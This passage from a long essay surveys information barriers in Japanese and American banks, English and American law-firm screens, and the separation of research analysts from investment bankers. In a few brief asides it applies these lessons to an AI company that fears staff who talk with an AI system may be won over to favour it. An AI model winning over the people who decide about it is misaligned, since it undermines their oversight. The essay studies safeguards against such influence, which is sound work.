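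Officials inspected the firms on site and found that the barrier had failed. On 14 June 2024, the Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Recommendation for administrative disciplinary action against MUFG Bank, Ltd* (2024) proposed action against the bank and both securities firms. Ten days later the Financial Services Agency (2024), Japan's financial regulator, ordered all three to improve their operations. In a passage quoted by Finance Magnates, the regulator said they had repeatedly shared information although they knew the clients had asked them not to. Some of the information was material enough to affect investment decisions.

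Staff had therefore shared client information deliberately, knowing the rule. The regulator also found that the bank had negotiated share underwriting on behalf of one of the securities firms. The bank had allegedly tied some loan agreements to a larger share of the underwriting for that firm. MUFG later attributed the misconduct mainly to its efforts to make the bank and the securities firms combine their strengths and win business together.

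The existing studies of banks' trading would probably have missed this leak. The securities firms could use the information to win underwriting work, so the profit would appear as fees rather than as gains from well-timed trades.

The direct penalties were small. MUFG's *Regarding Sanctions from Tokyo Stock Exchange and Osaka Exchange* (2024) reported that the Tokyo exchange had fined one of the securities firms 40 million yen (roughly $280,000) and that the Osaka exchange had reprimanded it. Losing customers may have hurt more. Bloomberg Law's *MUFG Penalized by Japan's Regulator for Client Info Breach* (2024) reported that some clients had taken their bond underwriting elsewhere. They could respond this way because the regulator had told them what happened.

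### Informal contact and executives above the wall

Regulators can examine information barriers before a scandal occurs. For the SEC staff's 2012 report, examiners looked at ordinary working habits as much as misconduct. The informal contact they found matters mainly because firms kept no record of it.

Without a record of wall-crossings, a compliance officer has nothing to compare a suspicious trade with. Suppose a trader buys 50,000 Birch shares on a Tuesday, and Birch announces a takeover that Friday. If the firm logs its wall-crossings, the officer can see whether and when anyone brought the trader over the wall. But if a banker simply stopped at the trader's desk on Monday, the officer can only ask the two of them what they talked about. The lack of a record also hurts innocent people, who can't prove that they were talking about something else.

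Sinclair's position at Citigroup in 2005 shows why the examiners also worried about unmonitored executives above the wall. He learned a week in advance that Toll would launch its bid, and he also managed the division whose traders could profit from it. He seems to have behaved responsibly, but his conversation with Darwell still passed the first hint across the wall. An executive with worse motives would have had the same access and authority over the traders.

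According to the Corporate and Financial Weekly Digest (2012), the examiners also found gaps in how some firms reviewed trading by customers and affiliated fund managers. Some firms did not properly review staff who received inside information through work outside investment banking. These gaps could let the leaks from lenders to affiliated funds that Massa and Rehman inferred go unnoticed.

The staff added that these concerns did not necessarily amount to violations of the law. A firm could therefore let its bankers and traders talk informally every day, keep no notes, and still comply. According to Financial Planning's *Broker-Dealers' Private Information Not Private Enough*, the staff concluded that practices in certain areas "were more informal" and planned to keep reviewing them.

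### What enforcement can establish

In the Goldman order, the SEC penalized weak procedures without proving a leak, and it did the same in a smaller case against the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott. According to CCBJ, Janney had a rule that only compliance staff could chaperone meetings between bankers and research staff, but failed to enforce it. Janney paid $850,000 without admitting or denying the findings. Penalizing weak procedures is sensible because it lets the authorities act before anyone is harmed.

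Regulators found that information had crossed the barriers at Morgan Stanley and MUFG, but outsiders must rely mostly on the authorities' accounts because the firms settled or complied and no trial tested the evidence. Only the Citigroup case went through a contested hearing, and the regulator, ASIC, lost. That doesn't prove the barrier was sound, because the outcome depended partly on the legal meaning of "officer" and the exact wording of ASIC's claim. Jacobson found that Darwell gave nothing away, but he relied on the two men's accounts of a conversation that nobody else heard.

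These cases are biased towards leaks that were easier to detect. The exchange noticed Citigroup because the price and volume of Patrick shares had surged. Goldman ran its huddles openly within the firm for years, until a journalist wrote about them. Morgan Stanley's desk leaked repeatedly for three years. At MUFG, inspectors could visit the offices and examine how the firms handled client information. A banker who once told a friend on the trading desk to be careful with Birch would have left none of these traces. The Kluger and Metro prosecutions had a similar bias, since both men passed on tips repeatedly.

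Enforcement cases are better evidence of which routes exist than of how often people use them. In the Goldman, Morgan Stanley and MUFG cases, the contact that endangered the secret was a way for the firm to make money, which the trading studies could not show. Goldman wanted commissions, Morgan Stanley wanted less risk on its block trades, and MUFG wanted underwriting work for its securities arms. Much of the time, their staff were doing what the firm rewarded them for, rather than evading an employer that wanted the barrier to hold. Goldman's compliance department had even drafted a rule for the meetings, but the firm never adopted it.

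## Ethical screens in law firms: the courts' test and the evidence

Regulators judged the barriers at Goldman Sachs and MUFG by what staff had already done, but courts usually have to rule on a law firm's barrier before any secret has passed. When a former client asks a judge to remove a firm from a case, the judge has to predict whether the barrier will prevent leaks. An AI company that planned to rely on a barrier would have to make the same prediction.

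### Why one lawyer can disqualify a whole firm

Suppose an associate at a small New York firm spends a month on research for a manufacturer that is suing a competitor. She learns which claims her colleagues think are weak and how much their client would accept to settle. The competitor's law firm, which has 900 lawyers, then offers her a job. If she accepts, she can't work on the case for the other side. Under the rule of imputation, her new colleagues can't either, because the law presumes that they know whatever she knows. The competitor would have to find new lawyers in the middle of the case and pay them to learn it.

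The presumption is based on how closely the lawyers in a firm work together. They share files, clients and profits, and outsiders cannot tell what they say to each other. In 1976 an American appeal court disqualified a lawyer's partners along with him because of the "peculiarly close relationship existing among legal partners" (Minkoff, Lockhart and Syracuse, 2025, *Can Ethical Screens Resolve Conflicts of Interest?*, a column for the New York State Bar Association).

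A firm can rebut the presumption with an ethical screen, which isolates the newcomer from the case while the firm continues to work on it. Supporters of screens argue that courts devised the presumption for small firms whose lawyers rarely left, and that the profession no longer works that way. McVea (2000), in *Heard it through the Grapevine*, cites a survey covering 1996 to 1998 in which more than 70% of the firms questioned had approached, or been approached by, another firm about a merger. He also quotes a lawyer in the City, London's financial district, who warned that the City would "grind to a halt" if everyone applied the rules on confidential information literally.

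City firms have an interest in this argument, since a firm that can't use a screen has to turn work away. But clients also lose when they can't have the lawyers they want. American litigants had also learned to file disqualification motions as a tactic, because even a failed motion uses up the other side's time and money.

### The prince's accountants

The leading English case is *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. According to the judgment, KPMG, then one of the world's five largest accountancy firms, had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which manages the government's wealth, since 1983. Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother, chaired the agency for many years, during which large sums left its core funds in what the agency called special transfers. KPMG accepted the board's yearly assurance that the transfers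 were for the government's benefit and investigated no further.

From 1996 to 1998 the prince also personally employed KPMG in a large lawsuit. The firm's forensic accounting department in London, which had more than 100 staff, did most of this work, code-named Project Lucy. The accountants interviewed witnesses, drafted subpoenas and prepared ideas for cross-examination. They learned what the prince owned, where it was, and which companies he held it through. In all, 168 people at KPMG worked on assignments for him, and the firm earned about £4.6 million.

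In March 1998 the prince lost his brother's favour and his post at the agency. The government set up a task force to investigate the agency, and in July it asked KPMG's forensic accountants to trace the special transfers and help recover the assets. KPMG called this work Project Gemma. Three partners met the firm's solicitors on 3 July and concluded that there was no conflict, reasoning that KPMG had stopped acting for the prince more than two months before, although the formal instruction to end Project Lucy had come only seven weeks earlier. KPMG did not tell the prince about the new work or ask for his consent.

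The partners did set up an information barrier the same day. Nobody who held confidential information from Project Lucy could join Project Gemma. About 50 people worked on Gemma, and 11 of them had earlier worked for the prince, though KPMG maintained that none of them knew anything confidential. Most of the work took place in Brunei. The London staff had their own file servers and used a room with restricted access in a different building from the forensic department. KPMG's solicitors held the paper records of Project Lucy, and KPMG deleted the electronic ones.

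The solicitors then interviewed everyone on Gemma, and all of them swore that they held no confidential information from the prince. The solicitors also reached 146 people who had worked for him, and these people confirmed that they had not discussed confidential matters outside their team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.

This barrier was far more careful than the one at Merrill Lynch, where one man's promise had protected Douglas Aircraft's forecasts, but the judges disagreed about whether it was enough. Mr Justice Pumfrey issued an injunction stopping Project Gemma on 15 September, when KPMG had spent over 7,500 hours on the agency's work since June. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction by two votes to one, with the majority finding his standard unrealistic and likely to obstruct large international firms. In November the House of Lords unanimously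 restored the injunction but let KPMG continue as the agency's auditor.

### What the firm has to prove

Until then English courts had followed *Rakusen*, a 1912 decision that allowed a solicitor to act against a former client unless there was a significant risk that confidential information would reach the other side or be misused. According to the law report by O'Hanlon (1999), *Injunction to prevent accountants from acting*, Lord Millett, who gave the main judgment, thought this unfair to the former client, who had never agreed to run any avoidable risk. He held that a court should step in unless it is satisfied that there is no real risk of disclosure, as opposed to a merely theoretical one.

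The former client has to prove that the firm holds information he gave in confidence and has not agreed to release, and that this information is or may be relevant to work for someone whose interests are opposed to his. This is easy to show. Legal Futures' *High Court grants injunction to stop former in-house solicitor acting against ex-employer* describes a 2017 case in which the judge said the former employers did not need to list each secret.

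The burden then shifts to the firm to show that the information will not reach the people working for the new client. The court assumes that information moves around a firm unless the firm takes special measures. Lord Millett took his wording from a Canadian judgment that had asked for clear and convincing evidence of "all reasonable measures", but replaced "all reasonable" with "effective".

That change makes the English test stricter than the tests for banks. Under Lord Millett's test, a firm can lose even if it has taken every reasonable precaution. The American Act of 1988 requires a broker's rules to be "reasonably designed", and the Australian court that cleared Citigroup asked whether its arrangements could reasonably be expected to work. KPMG's barrier might well have passed either of those tests.

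KPMG lost mainly because its barrier ran through one department. CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) reports that Lord Millett contrasted this barrier with the standing arrangements that good practice requires between departments in financial firms. A bank's loan officers and traders do different jobs, but KPMG's forensic accountants constantly worked together, and people rotated between both teams and other projects. For example, a man who worked on Lucy in 1997 might share a third project with a woman from Gemma in the autumn of 1998. If she complains that she can't find out who owns a certain hotel and he looks surprised that she doesn't know, his reaction may give her a clue, even though neither meant to break a rule.

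The other objection was that KPMG had created the barrier just for this engagement. Lord Millett said an effective wall should be "an established part of the organisational structure of the firm", and should not depend on staff swearing that they had no confidential information and would disclose none. The affidavits were only as reliable as each person's memory and judgment of what was confidential. A junior who once typed a list of companies might honestly swear that she knew nothing, then recognise one of the names a month later.

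CMS Law-Now quotes the Lords describing KPMG as a firm that was very experienced with barriers and constantly reminded its staff about confidentiality. But Pumfrey had already said that such barriers were poorly suited to preventing accidental disclosure, and KPMG's experience did not remove that problem.

Lord Hope said a court should demand so much in advance because, after a leak, the former client may find it very difficult to prove how and when the information got out, or who passed it to whom. Everything is therefore likely to depend on the precautions. The same difficulty led researchers to study banks' trading records, but the courts responded by changing who bears the burden of proof, so the prince did not have to show that anyone had leaked information.

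The test's weakness is that no firm can prove the absence of risk. McVea observes that nobody can eliminate unwitting disclosure altogether. In practice, judges have to decide which risks are real and which are fanciful without figures to help them.

An information barrier also does not satisfy a firm's duty of loyalty to a current client. The digest *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* records that Lord Millett held that a firm may not act both for and against the same client at the same time without consent. Separating the two teams would not remove the need for consent, because the client objects to the firm working against him as well as to the risk of a leak.

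### Why the case governs solicitors

KPMG's forensic accountants had done much of what solicitors do in a lawsuit, and KPMG conceded that the court should treat them in the same way as solicitors. The Lords therefore decided the case under the law on solicitors and replaced the 1912 test, which came from a solicitor's case. Lord Hope added a broader reason, that the duty comes from the confidential relationship between client and adviser, which arises in many kinds of work.

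The Law Gazette, a magazine for solicitors, soon advised readers who wanted to set up partnerships combining lawyers with other professionals to take note of the ruling. An unnamed City lawyer told Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) that barriers inside a single department would be very difficult to set up. According to Accountancy Age, the Lords expected departments to be physically separate, even in their dining areas.

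A few months later, in the England and Wales High Court's *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (1999), Mr Justice Laddie applied the test to a merger. Some 659 investors in a syndicate at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, were suing the syndicate's auditors, Pannell Kerr Forster, for negligence. Their expert was Frank Attwood, a partner at another accountancy firm, Robson Rhodes. He had attended meetings about the strengths and weaknesses of the investors' case and their tactics. On 8 March 1999 he telephoned one of the investors to say that Robson Rhodes and Pannell Kerr Forster planned to merge. One of the investors said in evidence that even "an innocent answer, or a silence" could now help the other side.

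Robson Rhodes argued that its position was nothing like KPMG's. It said that only Attwood, two colleagues and perhaps a couple of secretaries in the firm knew anything, and that the firm had earned only about £67,000 from the work. It challenged the investors to describe one way a harmful leak could happen. Laddie refused to require this, because nobody can tell in advance how mistakes will happen. He said that limiting the secret to a few people might reduce the risk but did not make it fanciful.

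He also rejected the investors' argument that a barrier built after the problem arose must fail. He said the crucial question was "will the barriers work?" and took Lord Millett to mean only that established barriers are more likely to work than improvised ones. He let the merger go ahead, but until the lawsuits ended he barred the three accountants from working in the same premises as anybody involved in the audits or the defence, and from having professional contact with them.

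Laddie did not restrict social contact, and called the idea of a leak at a social event fanciful. Many of the tips that Ahern traced did pass between friends, but those friends could trade on what they heard. Attwood had much less reason to talk, since under the merger terms the new firm would not be liable for what Pannell Kerr Forster owed the investors.

Later English courts seem to have followed Laddie's reading. According to Mondaq's *English court refuses to grant an order restraining a firm of solicitors*, a company in the Glencairn case feared that the law firm Virtuoso would use what it had learned about the company's position in earlier settlement talks. Virtuoso had put a barrier in place, and the court let the firm keep acting. In 2022 the Bank of London also failed to stop the law firm Simmons & Simmons from acting against it. According to CMS's *High Court refuses to restrain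 city firm from acting against former client*, the judge found that the firm had set up an effective barrier as soon as practicable, and gave considerable weight to its solicitors' statements about what they had done.

In KPMG's case, the Lords were unwilling to accept a barrier that relied on statements of that kind. Courts still cite the 1998 test, but a firm that acts quickly and explains itself well now has a good chance of passing it.

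### The American rules

In the United States each state sets its own rules for lawyers, but the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules that states may adopt or alter. In the 2000s the ABA changed Model Rule 1.10, which deals with imputation, so that a firm hiring a lawyer from another firm can avoid imputation without the former client's consent. To do so, the firm must screen the new lawyer in time, give her no part of the fee, and send the former client written notice of the screening procedures. It must also certify, at the start and at regular intervals, that it is following those procedures.

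Not every state has accepted this, and New York long refused. Its highest court set out its position in 1999 in *Kassis*, a case about an associate, Arnold, who had joined the opposing firm in a lawsuit he had worked on. *Chinese Wall Fends Off Disqualification in First Department*, from New York Legal Ethics, describes the new firm's plan. The lead lawyer would keep the whole file, fifteen folders, in his own office, and Arnold would sit a substantial distance away. Arnold was not to touch the file or discuss the case with anyone at the firm, and nobody would hold a meeting about it in his presence. The firm also showed the opposing lawyer the layout of its office.

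An intermediate appeal court accepted the screen, but the highest court rejected it. Arnold had handled depositions and discovery conferences in the case, and the court thought this extensive involvement made it especially hard to rebut the presumption that he held important secrets. Its decision did not depend on any finding that he had told his new colleagues anything. Lower courts then tried to work out how broadly the ruling applied. New York Legal Ethics' *Revisiting "Kassis"* reports that one appeal court took it to depend on Arnold's leading role and his regular contact with the client.

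Federal judges in New York were more willing to accept screens after 2005, when their appeals court said it saw no reason why isolating a lawyer could not protect secrets in appropriate cases. State judges often still disqualified firms, even over lawyers who had played a minor part. Minkoff and colleagues write that outcomes became harder and harder to predict, so even a junior lawyer took a risk by changing firms.

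New York amended its rule in January 2025, seven years after a bar committee proposed the change. Firms may now screen a newcomer without the former client's consent, unless the matter was litigation in which the newcomer substantially participated in managing the case or had continuing authority over important decisions. The associate in the example could therefore move to the 900-lawyer firm, but the partner who ran her case could not join her unless the firm gave up the competitor as a client. Minkoff and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that it was not yet clear how strictly the courts would enforce the exception. California's rule, in force since November 2018, similarly allows a screen only if the lawyer did not substantially participate in the earlier matter.

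Both states are thus least willing to accept screens for the people who know most. Applied to an AI company, that approach would allow a barrier around an employee who had tested the system for an afternoon, but not around a researcher who had spent a year talking with it.

The 2025 amendments also changed how New York treats personal interests. Suppose the associate's family trust owns a third of the manufacturer. She can't act against the manufacturer, because she would lose money if her side won. Previously, her interest would have barred the whole firm. Now it bars her colleagues only if a reasonable lawyer would see a significant risk that it would affect their work. New York therefore no longer presumes that lawyers in a firm share each other's biases, though it still presumes that they share what they know. An AI company would need to guard more against shared bias than shared knowledge,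 since its main fear is that an interlocutor who favours the system will win over the deciders.

### What courts look for in a screen

The most detailed account of a good screen is *Elements of Effective Ethical Screens* (2021), an opinion by the California Lawyers Association's ethics committee. Under the opinion, the firm must act as soon as reasonably possible after anyone there discovers the conflict. If the newcomer has already given material information to the people on the case, any screen is too late.

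Firm size matters because people in a small office can't avoid each other. An American appeal court doubted a screen in one case because the firm was relatively small. The California committee suggests that a small firm or practice group may have to keep the newcomer away from the lawyers on the case as well as the case itself. It might also have to stop them from working together on unrelated matters or sharing a secretary.

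The degree of overlap between the two matters is also important. In KPMG's case, nobody disputed that information from Project Lucy was or might be relevant to Project Gemma. But the American court that worried about the small firm disqualified it even though the relevance of the newcomer's information was not particularly clear.

The committee expects firms to prevent the screened lawyer from opening files on the current case and her colleagues from opening any files she brought with her.

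Courts also look at who supervises whom. A screened lawyer may feel obliged to help the lawyers on the case if they supervise her. If she supervises them, they may feel pressure to tell her things or to follow policies she has set. In a San Francisco case, the California Supreme Court disqualified an entire government office, despite its screening efforts, because the conflict belonged to the head of the office. An AI company whose chief executive talks with the system every day would have the same problem, and barriers lower in the company would not solve it.

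The ban on sharing the fee stops a screened lawyer from receiving payment tied to the case, but she may keep a salary or partnership share fixed by an earlier, independent agreement. If the case adds $2 million to the firm's profits and she takes 1% of them, she gains $20,000. The rule therefore removes a special reward for leaking, but a screened partner still has the same financial interest in the firm's success as any other partner.

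Finally, the firm must tell the affected clients about the screen. The notice lets a former client suggest improvements or object to the procedures, but the client can't learn from it whether anyone follows them. The committee believes that firms must also tell clients about a breach, though it notes that California authorities do not directly discuss the question.

### Professional trust and the lack of measurement

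Some of a lawyer's reasons to respect a screen do not apply to a bank's trader. California requires a lawyer to protect a client's secrets "at every peril to himself or herself". A lawyer who breaks that duty risks her licence, and her firm may lose the case, the client and its reputation. She would get no direct reward, whereas a tip to a bank's trading desk can produce a profit the same week. She has usually learned the secret through her own work for the client, so she knows whom she would be betraying.

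Former clients still have good reason to doubt that a screen is working. They can't enter the firm's offices or read its messages, and the people who assure them that it works are paid by their opponent. In *Kassis* the opposing lawyer could see how far apart the two offices were, but could not hear what the people in them said at lunch. Some judges have shared this doubt. In 1990 an Australian judge, Ipp, wrote that the name "Chinese wall" made something "relatively novel and porous" sound old and impenetrable.

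There is little evidence that could settle the disagreement. In the subtitle of *Screen Verité* (1997), Pizzimenti asked whether the rules on ethical screens reflect the truth about real law firms. For *Tangled Loyalties* (2002), Susan Shapiro interviewed people at law firms about conflicts of interest. Interviews are a good way to learn how firms build their screens and which rules lawyers find impractical, but they don't give a reliable count of leaks, since a lawyer may let something slip without knowing it.

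The methods researchers used on banks would be hard to apply to law firms, because a leak in a lawsuit leaves no trade to examine. It might lead to a well-aimed question in cross-examination or a settlement offer close to the lowest figure the other side would accept, but a good lawyer might have managed either without the leak. Settlement terms are also often secret, so researchers could seldom compare the settlements of screened firms with those of others.

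Court decisions don't fill the gap, because almost all of them come from disputes about whether a firm may rely on a screen. If the judge allows the screen, the case usually doesn't appear in the law reports again, so a screen that later fails unnoticed looks the same as one that worked.

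## Research analysts and investment bankers: a barrier against influence

Unlike lawyers behind an ethical screen, research analysts at investment banks publish their opinions, so outsiders can check whether they favour the companies that pay their employers. An analyst follows a group of companies, forecasts their earnings and rates their shares, typically on a scale from Buy to Sell. The bank's private-side investment bankers earn fees from some of the same companies for selling their shares and bonds and advising them on takeovers.

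The barrier between investment bankers and research analysts has to keep news of confidential deals from reaching the analysts. It also has to stop bankers from influencing what analysts publish, which they can do without sharing confidential information.

Suppose Birch, the dairy company, wants to raise $300 million by selling new shares, and the bank that manages the sale will charge 5%, or $15 million. An analyst at one of the competing banks thinks Birch's shares, which trade at $28, are worth about $20. If she publishes a Sell rating, Birch will probably hire another bank. A barrier that kept all of Birch's secrets from her wouldn't relieve this pressure, which comes from her own opinion of the shares and from knowing that her employer wants the work.

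### How bankers influenced ratings in the late 1990s

In December 1999 Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's influential internet analyst, set a price target of $300 for CMGI, an internet investment company that was buying other companies and regularly paid banking fees. Its shares were trading between $120 and $160. Merrill later had to hand over its internal emails to Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general. According to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002), one read, "This is going all the way to 5." By June 2002 CMGI's shares traded below a dollar. In other emails, Merrill's analysts called some of the bank's clients "dogs" or "disasters".

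One price target and one email don't prove much, since an analyst can change his mind when a market falls, but the emails as a whole were more damaging. Spitzer's office announced an enforcement action based on them in April 2002. The Alabama Securities Commission (2003) wrote that they showed pressure on analysts to recommend shares to please banking clients. Merrill settled with the states for $100 million without admitting wrongdoing.

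State and federal regulators then investigated other large banks. They alleged that bankers had inappropriate influence over analysts at ten firms from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later. They accused three of the firms, Merrill, Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Smith Barney (part of Citigroup), of publishing fraudulent research. The ten firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

The reforms that followed indicate how regulators thought the influence worked. The new rules stopped banks from basing analysts' pay on banking revenue, and stopped bankers from evaluating analysts or choosing which companies they covered. They also kept analysts out of pitches, the meetings where a bank competes for a company's business. Before the reforms, an analyst who helped the bankers could therefore expect a larger bonus and a better evaluation, and one who criticised a client could expect the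 opposite.

Some analysts may have believed in the companies they recommended. *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (Malmendier and Shanthikumar, 2007) proposed a way to distinguish them from analysts who strategically slanted their advice. Sincere optimists tend to publish both high ratings and high earnings forecasts, while strategic ones publish high ratings with less optimistic forecasts. Analysts at lending banks showed a similar mix of accurate earnings forecasts and optimistic recommendations. Rules on pay can remove the reward for strategic optimism, but they won't change the views of analysts who sincerely like a company.

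### The settlement of 2003

The ten firms finalised the Global Research Analyst Settlement with the regulators on 28 April 2003. The SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003) lists payments of $1,387.5 million, including $487.5 million in penalties and $387.5 million in returned improper gains. The firms also had to spend $432.5 million on independent research for their customers, and seven of them together paid $80 million towards investor education. Salomon Smith Barney paid the most, $400 million. Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners settled in 2004, bringing the number of firms to twelve.

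Blodget agreed to pay $4 million, and Jack Grubman, a former analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, agreed to pay $15 million. The settlement barred both men permanently from the securities business. Like the firms, they neither admitted nor denied the charges.

Some of the terms restricted contact between research and banking. The firms had to put the two in physically separate places, with separate reporting lines and separate legal and compliance staff. The SEC said they should communicate only as much as analysts needed for their "gatekeeper" role of helping the bank judge whether an offering is fit to sell. A chaperone had to be present whenever an analyst and a banker communicated.

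Other terms limited the bankers' power over analysts. Senior managers had to set the research budget without the bankers' input and without regard to specific banking revenues. Analysts' pay had to depend largely on the quality and accuracy of their research. These rules limit what a banker can do to an analyst who disappoints him, not what the two can tell each other, so they would still be useful if analysts and bankers talked every day.

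The settlement also made it easier for outsiders to check analysts' work. Each firm had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and forecasts every quarter. If a firm stopped covering a company, it had to publish a final report giving the reasons, so an analyst could not avoid a Sell rating by quietly dropping the company. For five years, each firm also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms. An independent monitor had to review each firm's compliance eighteen months after the court's judgment.

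### Less optimism and less bias

After a scandal over inflated ratings, analysts could be expected to publish fewer Buy ratings, but this would not show that the bankers had lost their influence. Suppose that in 1999 most analysts rated Birch a Hold, while the analyst at the bank that had sold Birch's shares rated it a Buy. By 2004 most analysts rate it a Sell and she rates it a Hold. She no longer recommends the shares, but she still rates her bank's client one step higher than most analysts do, so her bias is as large as before.

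Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, examined ratings before and after the settlement and regulators' related industry-wide rules. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Overall, ratings became less informative. Many firms also replaced their five-grade scales with three grades.

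After the changes, analysts were no more likely to give a company an optimistic rating if it had ties to their own bank. But analysts with such ties were still reluctant to give pessimistic ratings. In an earlier abstract of the paper, Wang, Kadan and colleagues reported that analysts in general avoided pessimistic ratings of companies that had sold shares to the public, and that analysts whose employers had such ties were even more reluctant to give them.

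Influence could therefore have survived in the Hold ratings. An analyst who thinks a client's shares will fall can publish a Hold without saying anything openly false. Investors can't distinguish this Hold from an honest one, which may partly explain why neutral ratings became less informative. The switch to three grades is another possible reason, since it forced analysts to use one middle grade for a wider range of opinions.

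Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, measured bias more directly. They took each rating from 1998 to 2009 and subtracted the median rating of all analysts covering the same company. In the Birch example, the client's analyst would score one step above the median in both years, so a general fall in optimism would not look like a fall in bias. They counted an analyst as affiliated if her bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger. Earlier studies had mostly counted only share sales.

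They then compared affiliated analysts with others, before and after the settlement, at the twelve banks that had settled and at banks that had not. In both groups, affiliated analysts were strongly biased in favour of clients before the settlement. Afterwards, according to a summary by Larocque (2017), the bias at the twelve banks fell by as much as 81%. At the other banks, affiliated analysts continued to give more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than their competitors. The change in rating scales did not explain these results.

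Regulators had introduced new rules for the whole industry at about the same time, so the comparison suggests that the rules alone did little at the large banks that had escaped punishment. Corwin and colleagues conclude that the settlement worked by giving the banks that signed it more to lose from biased ratings. But those banks had paid large fines, suffered bad publicity and accepted stricter separation all at once, so the study can't show how much the barrier contributed. Regulators also didn't choose the twelve banks at random. If they picked those with the worst bias, it might have fallen somewhat anyway, though it probably wouldn't have disappeared completely, as the researchers found it had by the end of their sample.

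The bias that remained at the twelve banks in the first years came from analysts who had worked there before the settlement, while those hired afterwards showed none. Both groups worked behind the same barrier, so if separation alone had removed the bias, the earlier analysts should have lost it by the time the new ones arrived. Larocque suggests that the banks changed their culture, hiring or training. If an AI company put a barrier between people who had worked together for years, the barrier might not have its full effect until new staff joined.

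Analyst departures may also have helped. According to *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures, and Their Impact* (2016), a doctoral thesis, many of the industry's top-ranked analysts left bank research because of the ban on tying pay to banking revenue. Those who had earned the most from helping bankers presumably had the most reason to leave.

Influence also seems to have moved to places the rules covered less closely. After the settlement, analysts began to use the label "top pick" extensively for their best ideas. According to the working paper *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?*, banking clients were more likely to receive it. Top picks were also more valuable to investors than ordinary Buy ratings, so the label wasn't just a favour. But the bad picks were more likely to reflect strategic motives, and small investors, unlike institutions, could not tell them from the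 good ones.

The evidence from takeovers is less clear. *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2015) reports mixed results on analysts' optimism in the 90 days before a merger announcement.

Corwin and colleagues' measure may also miss some of the bias. Analysts at banks with no ties to Birch may still rate it highly because their banks hope to win its business. If several do, the median rises, and the affiliated analyst looks less biased than she is. The study therefore measures the optimism that an existing relationship adds to whatever optimism the whole industry shares.

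### The contest for Toys "R" Us

In April 2010 the toy retailer Toys "R" Us and the private equity firms that owned it invited ten banks to compete for roles in its planned sale of shares to the public. The company asked each bank's research analyst to make a separate presentation to its managers and owners on 5 May. FINRA found that the presentations were meant to check whether the analysts agreed with their own bankers, including on how to value the company. Each bank knew that its analyst's performance would be a key factor in whether it was hired.

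FINRA concluded that all ten banks had used their analysts to solicit business from Toys "R" Us and had explicitly or implicitly offered favourable research in return for a role in the proposed sale. Some analysts, for example, spoke positively about the company and the sale. Six of the banks also had inadequate procedures for supervising analysts' part in pitches. Toys "R" Us offered all ten banks a role but later abandoned the sale.

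An analyst who sincerely thought highly of Toys "R" Us could have used the same words as one who was trying to please it. FINRA didn't need to establish which analysts were sincere, because its rules ban implied promises as well as explicit ones. It fined the banks a total of $43.5 million in December 2014 (Fortune, 2014). The banks neither admitted nor denied the charges.

The company put pressure on the analysts by testing whether they agreed with their banks' bankers, so no banker had to. Suppose a bank's bankers have told the company that it is worth $6 billion, and the bank's analyst thinks $5 billion is closer. She may never have heard the bankers' figure, but she knows why the company has invited her and that a low valuation could lose her employer the job. Even a complete record of the conversations between analysts and bankers would not have shown this pressure, because it came from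 outside the bank.

Seven of the ten banks had been parties to the 2003 and 2004 settlements. The presentations took place only months after the period in which Corwin and colleagues found that bias had disappeared at those banks. The two findings are compatible because the study used published ratings. Toys "R" Us never sold shares for these analysts to rate, so they never had to honour their offers of favourable research, and a study of ratings couldn't detect them.

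The fines were also much smaller than before. Six of the seven banks had paid between $80 million and $400 million each in 2003, but none paid more than $5 million over Toys "R" Us. If the cost of punishment had kept analysts honest, as Corwin and colleagues suggest, fines this small would have had less effect.

### Which rules apply in 2026

The special terms of the 2003 settlement no longer bind the banks. A court removed or changed some of them in March 2010. In 2015 FINRA adopted Rule 2241, which covers conflicts of interest in research throughout the industry, and in 2025 the banks asked to be released from the remaining terms. Those terms included the firewall on communication between research and banking (Ropes & Gray, *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks*, 2025). The SEC consented that December, subject to the court's approval (*Global Research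 Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Robert Cook, FINRA's chief executive, has since confirmed that the federal court in New York approved the change, and he defends the decision in *Time to Move On*.

Rule 2241 keeps many of the same protections but leaves more to each bank's judgment. The table compares the settlement's original terms with the rule, as FINRA's *SEC Approves Consolidated Rule to Address Conflicts of Interest* (2015) describes it.

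| Route of influence | Settlement of 2003 | FINRA Rule 2241 |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with bankers | Firewall, with a chaperone for every communication | Barriers or other safeguards "reasonably designed" to protect analysts; chaperones where the bank thinks fit |
| Pay | No link to banking revenue and no input from bankers | No link to specific deals or contributions to banking; a committee without bankers reviews pay every year |
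| Research budget | Senior managers decide without bankers' input | Senior managers decide, except those engaged in banking |
| Choice of companies to cover | Bankers have no role | Bankers may give their views, but research managers decide |
| Pitches for business | No analysts | No analysts |
| Pressure from other staff | Mainly concerned with bankers | Also covers sales and trading staff |

In some respects the 2015 rule is stricter than the industry rules it replaced. Bankers may no longer read a draft report before publication, even to check its facts. The ban on retaliating against an analyst for an unfavourable report now covers all employees, not just bankers. Because it includes sales and trading staff, it also addresses the kind of pressure Goldman's analysts faced when traders' feedback counted towards their evaluations.

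However, the JOBS Act of 2012, which was meant to make it easier for smaller companies to raise money, does not let FINRA bar analysts from meetings between bankers and the managers of an "emerging growth company". An analyst in such a meeting can learn what the bankers want from how they talk to the client, even if they never speak to her.

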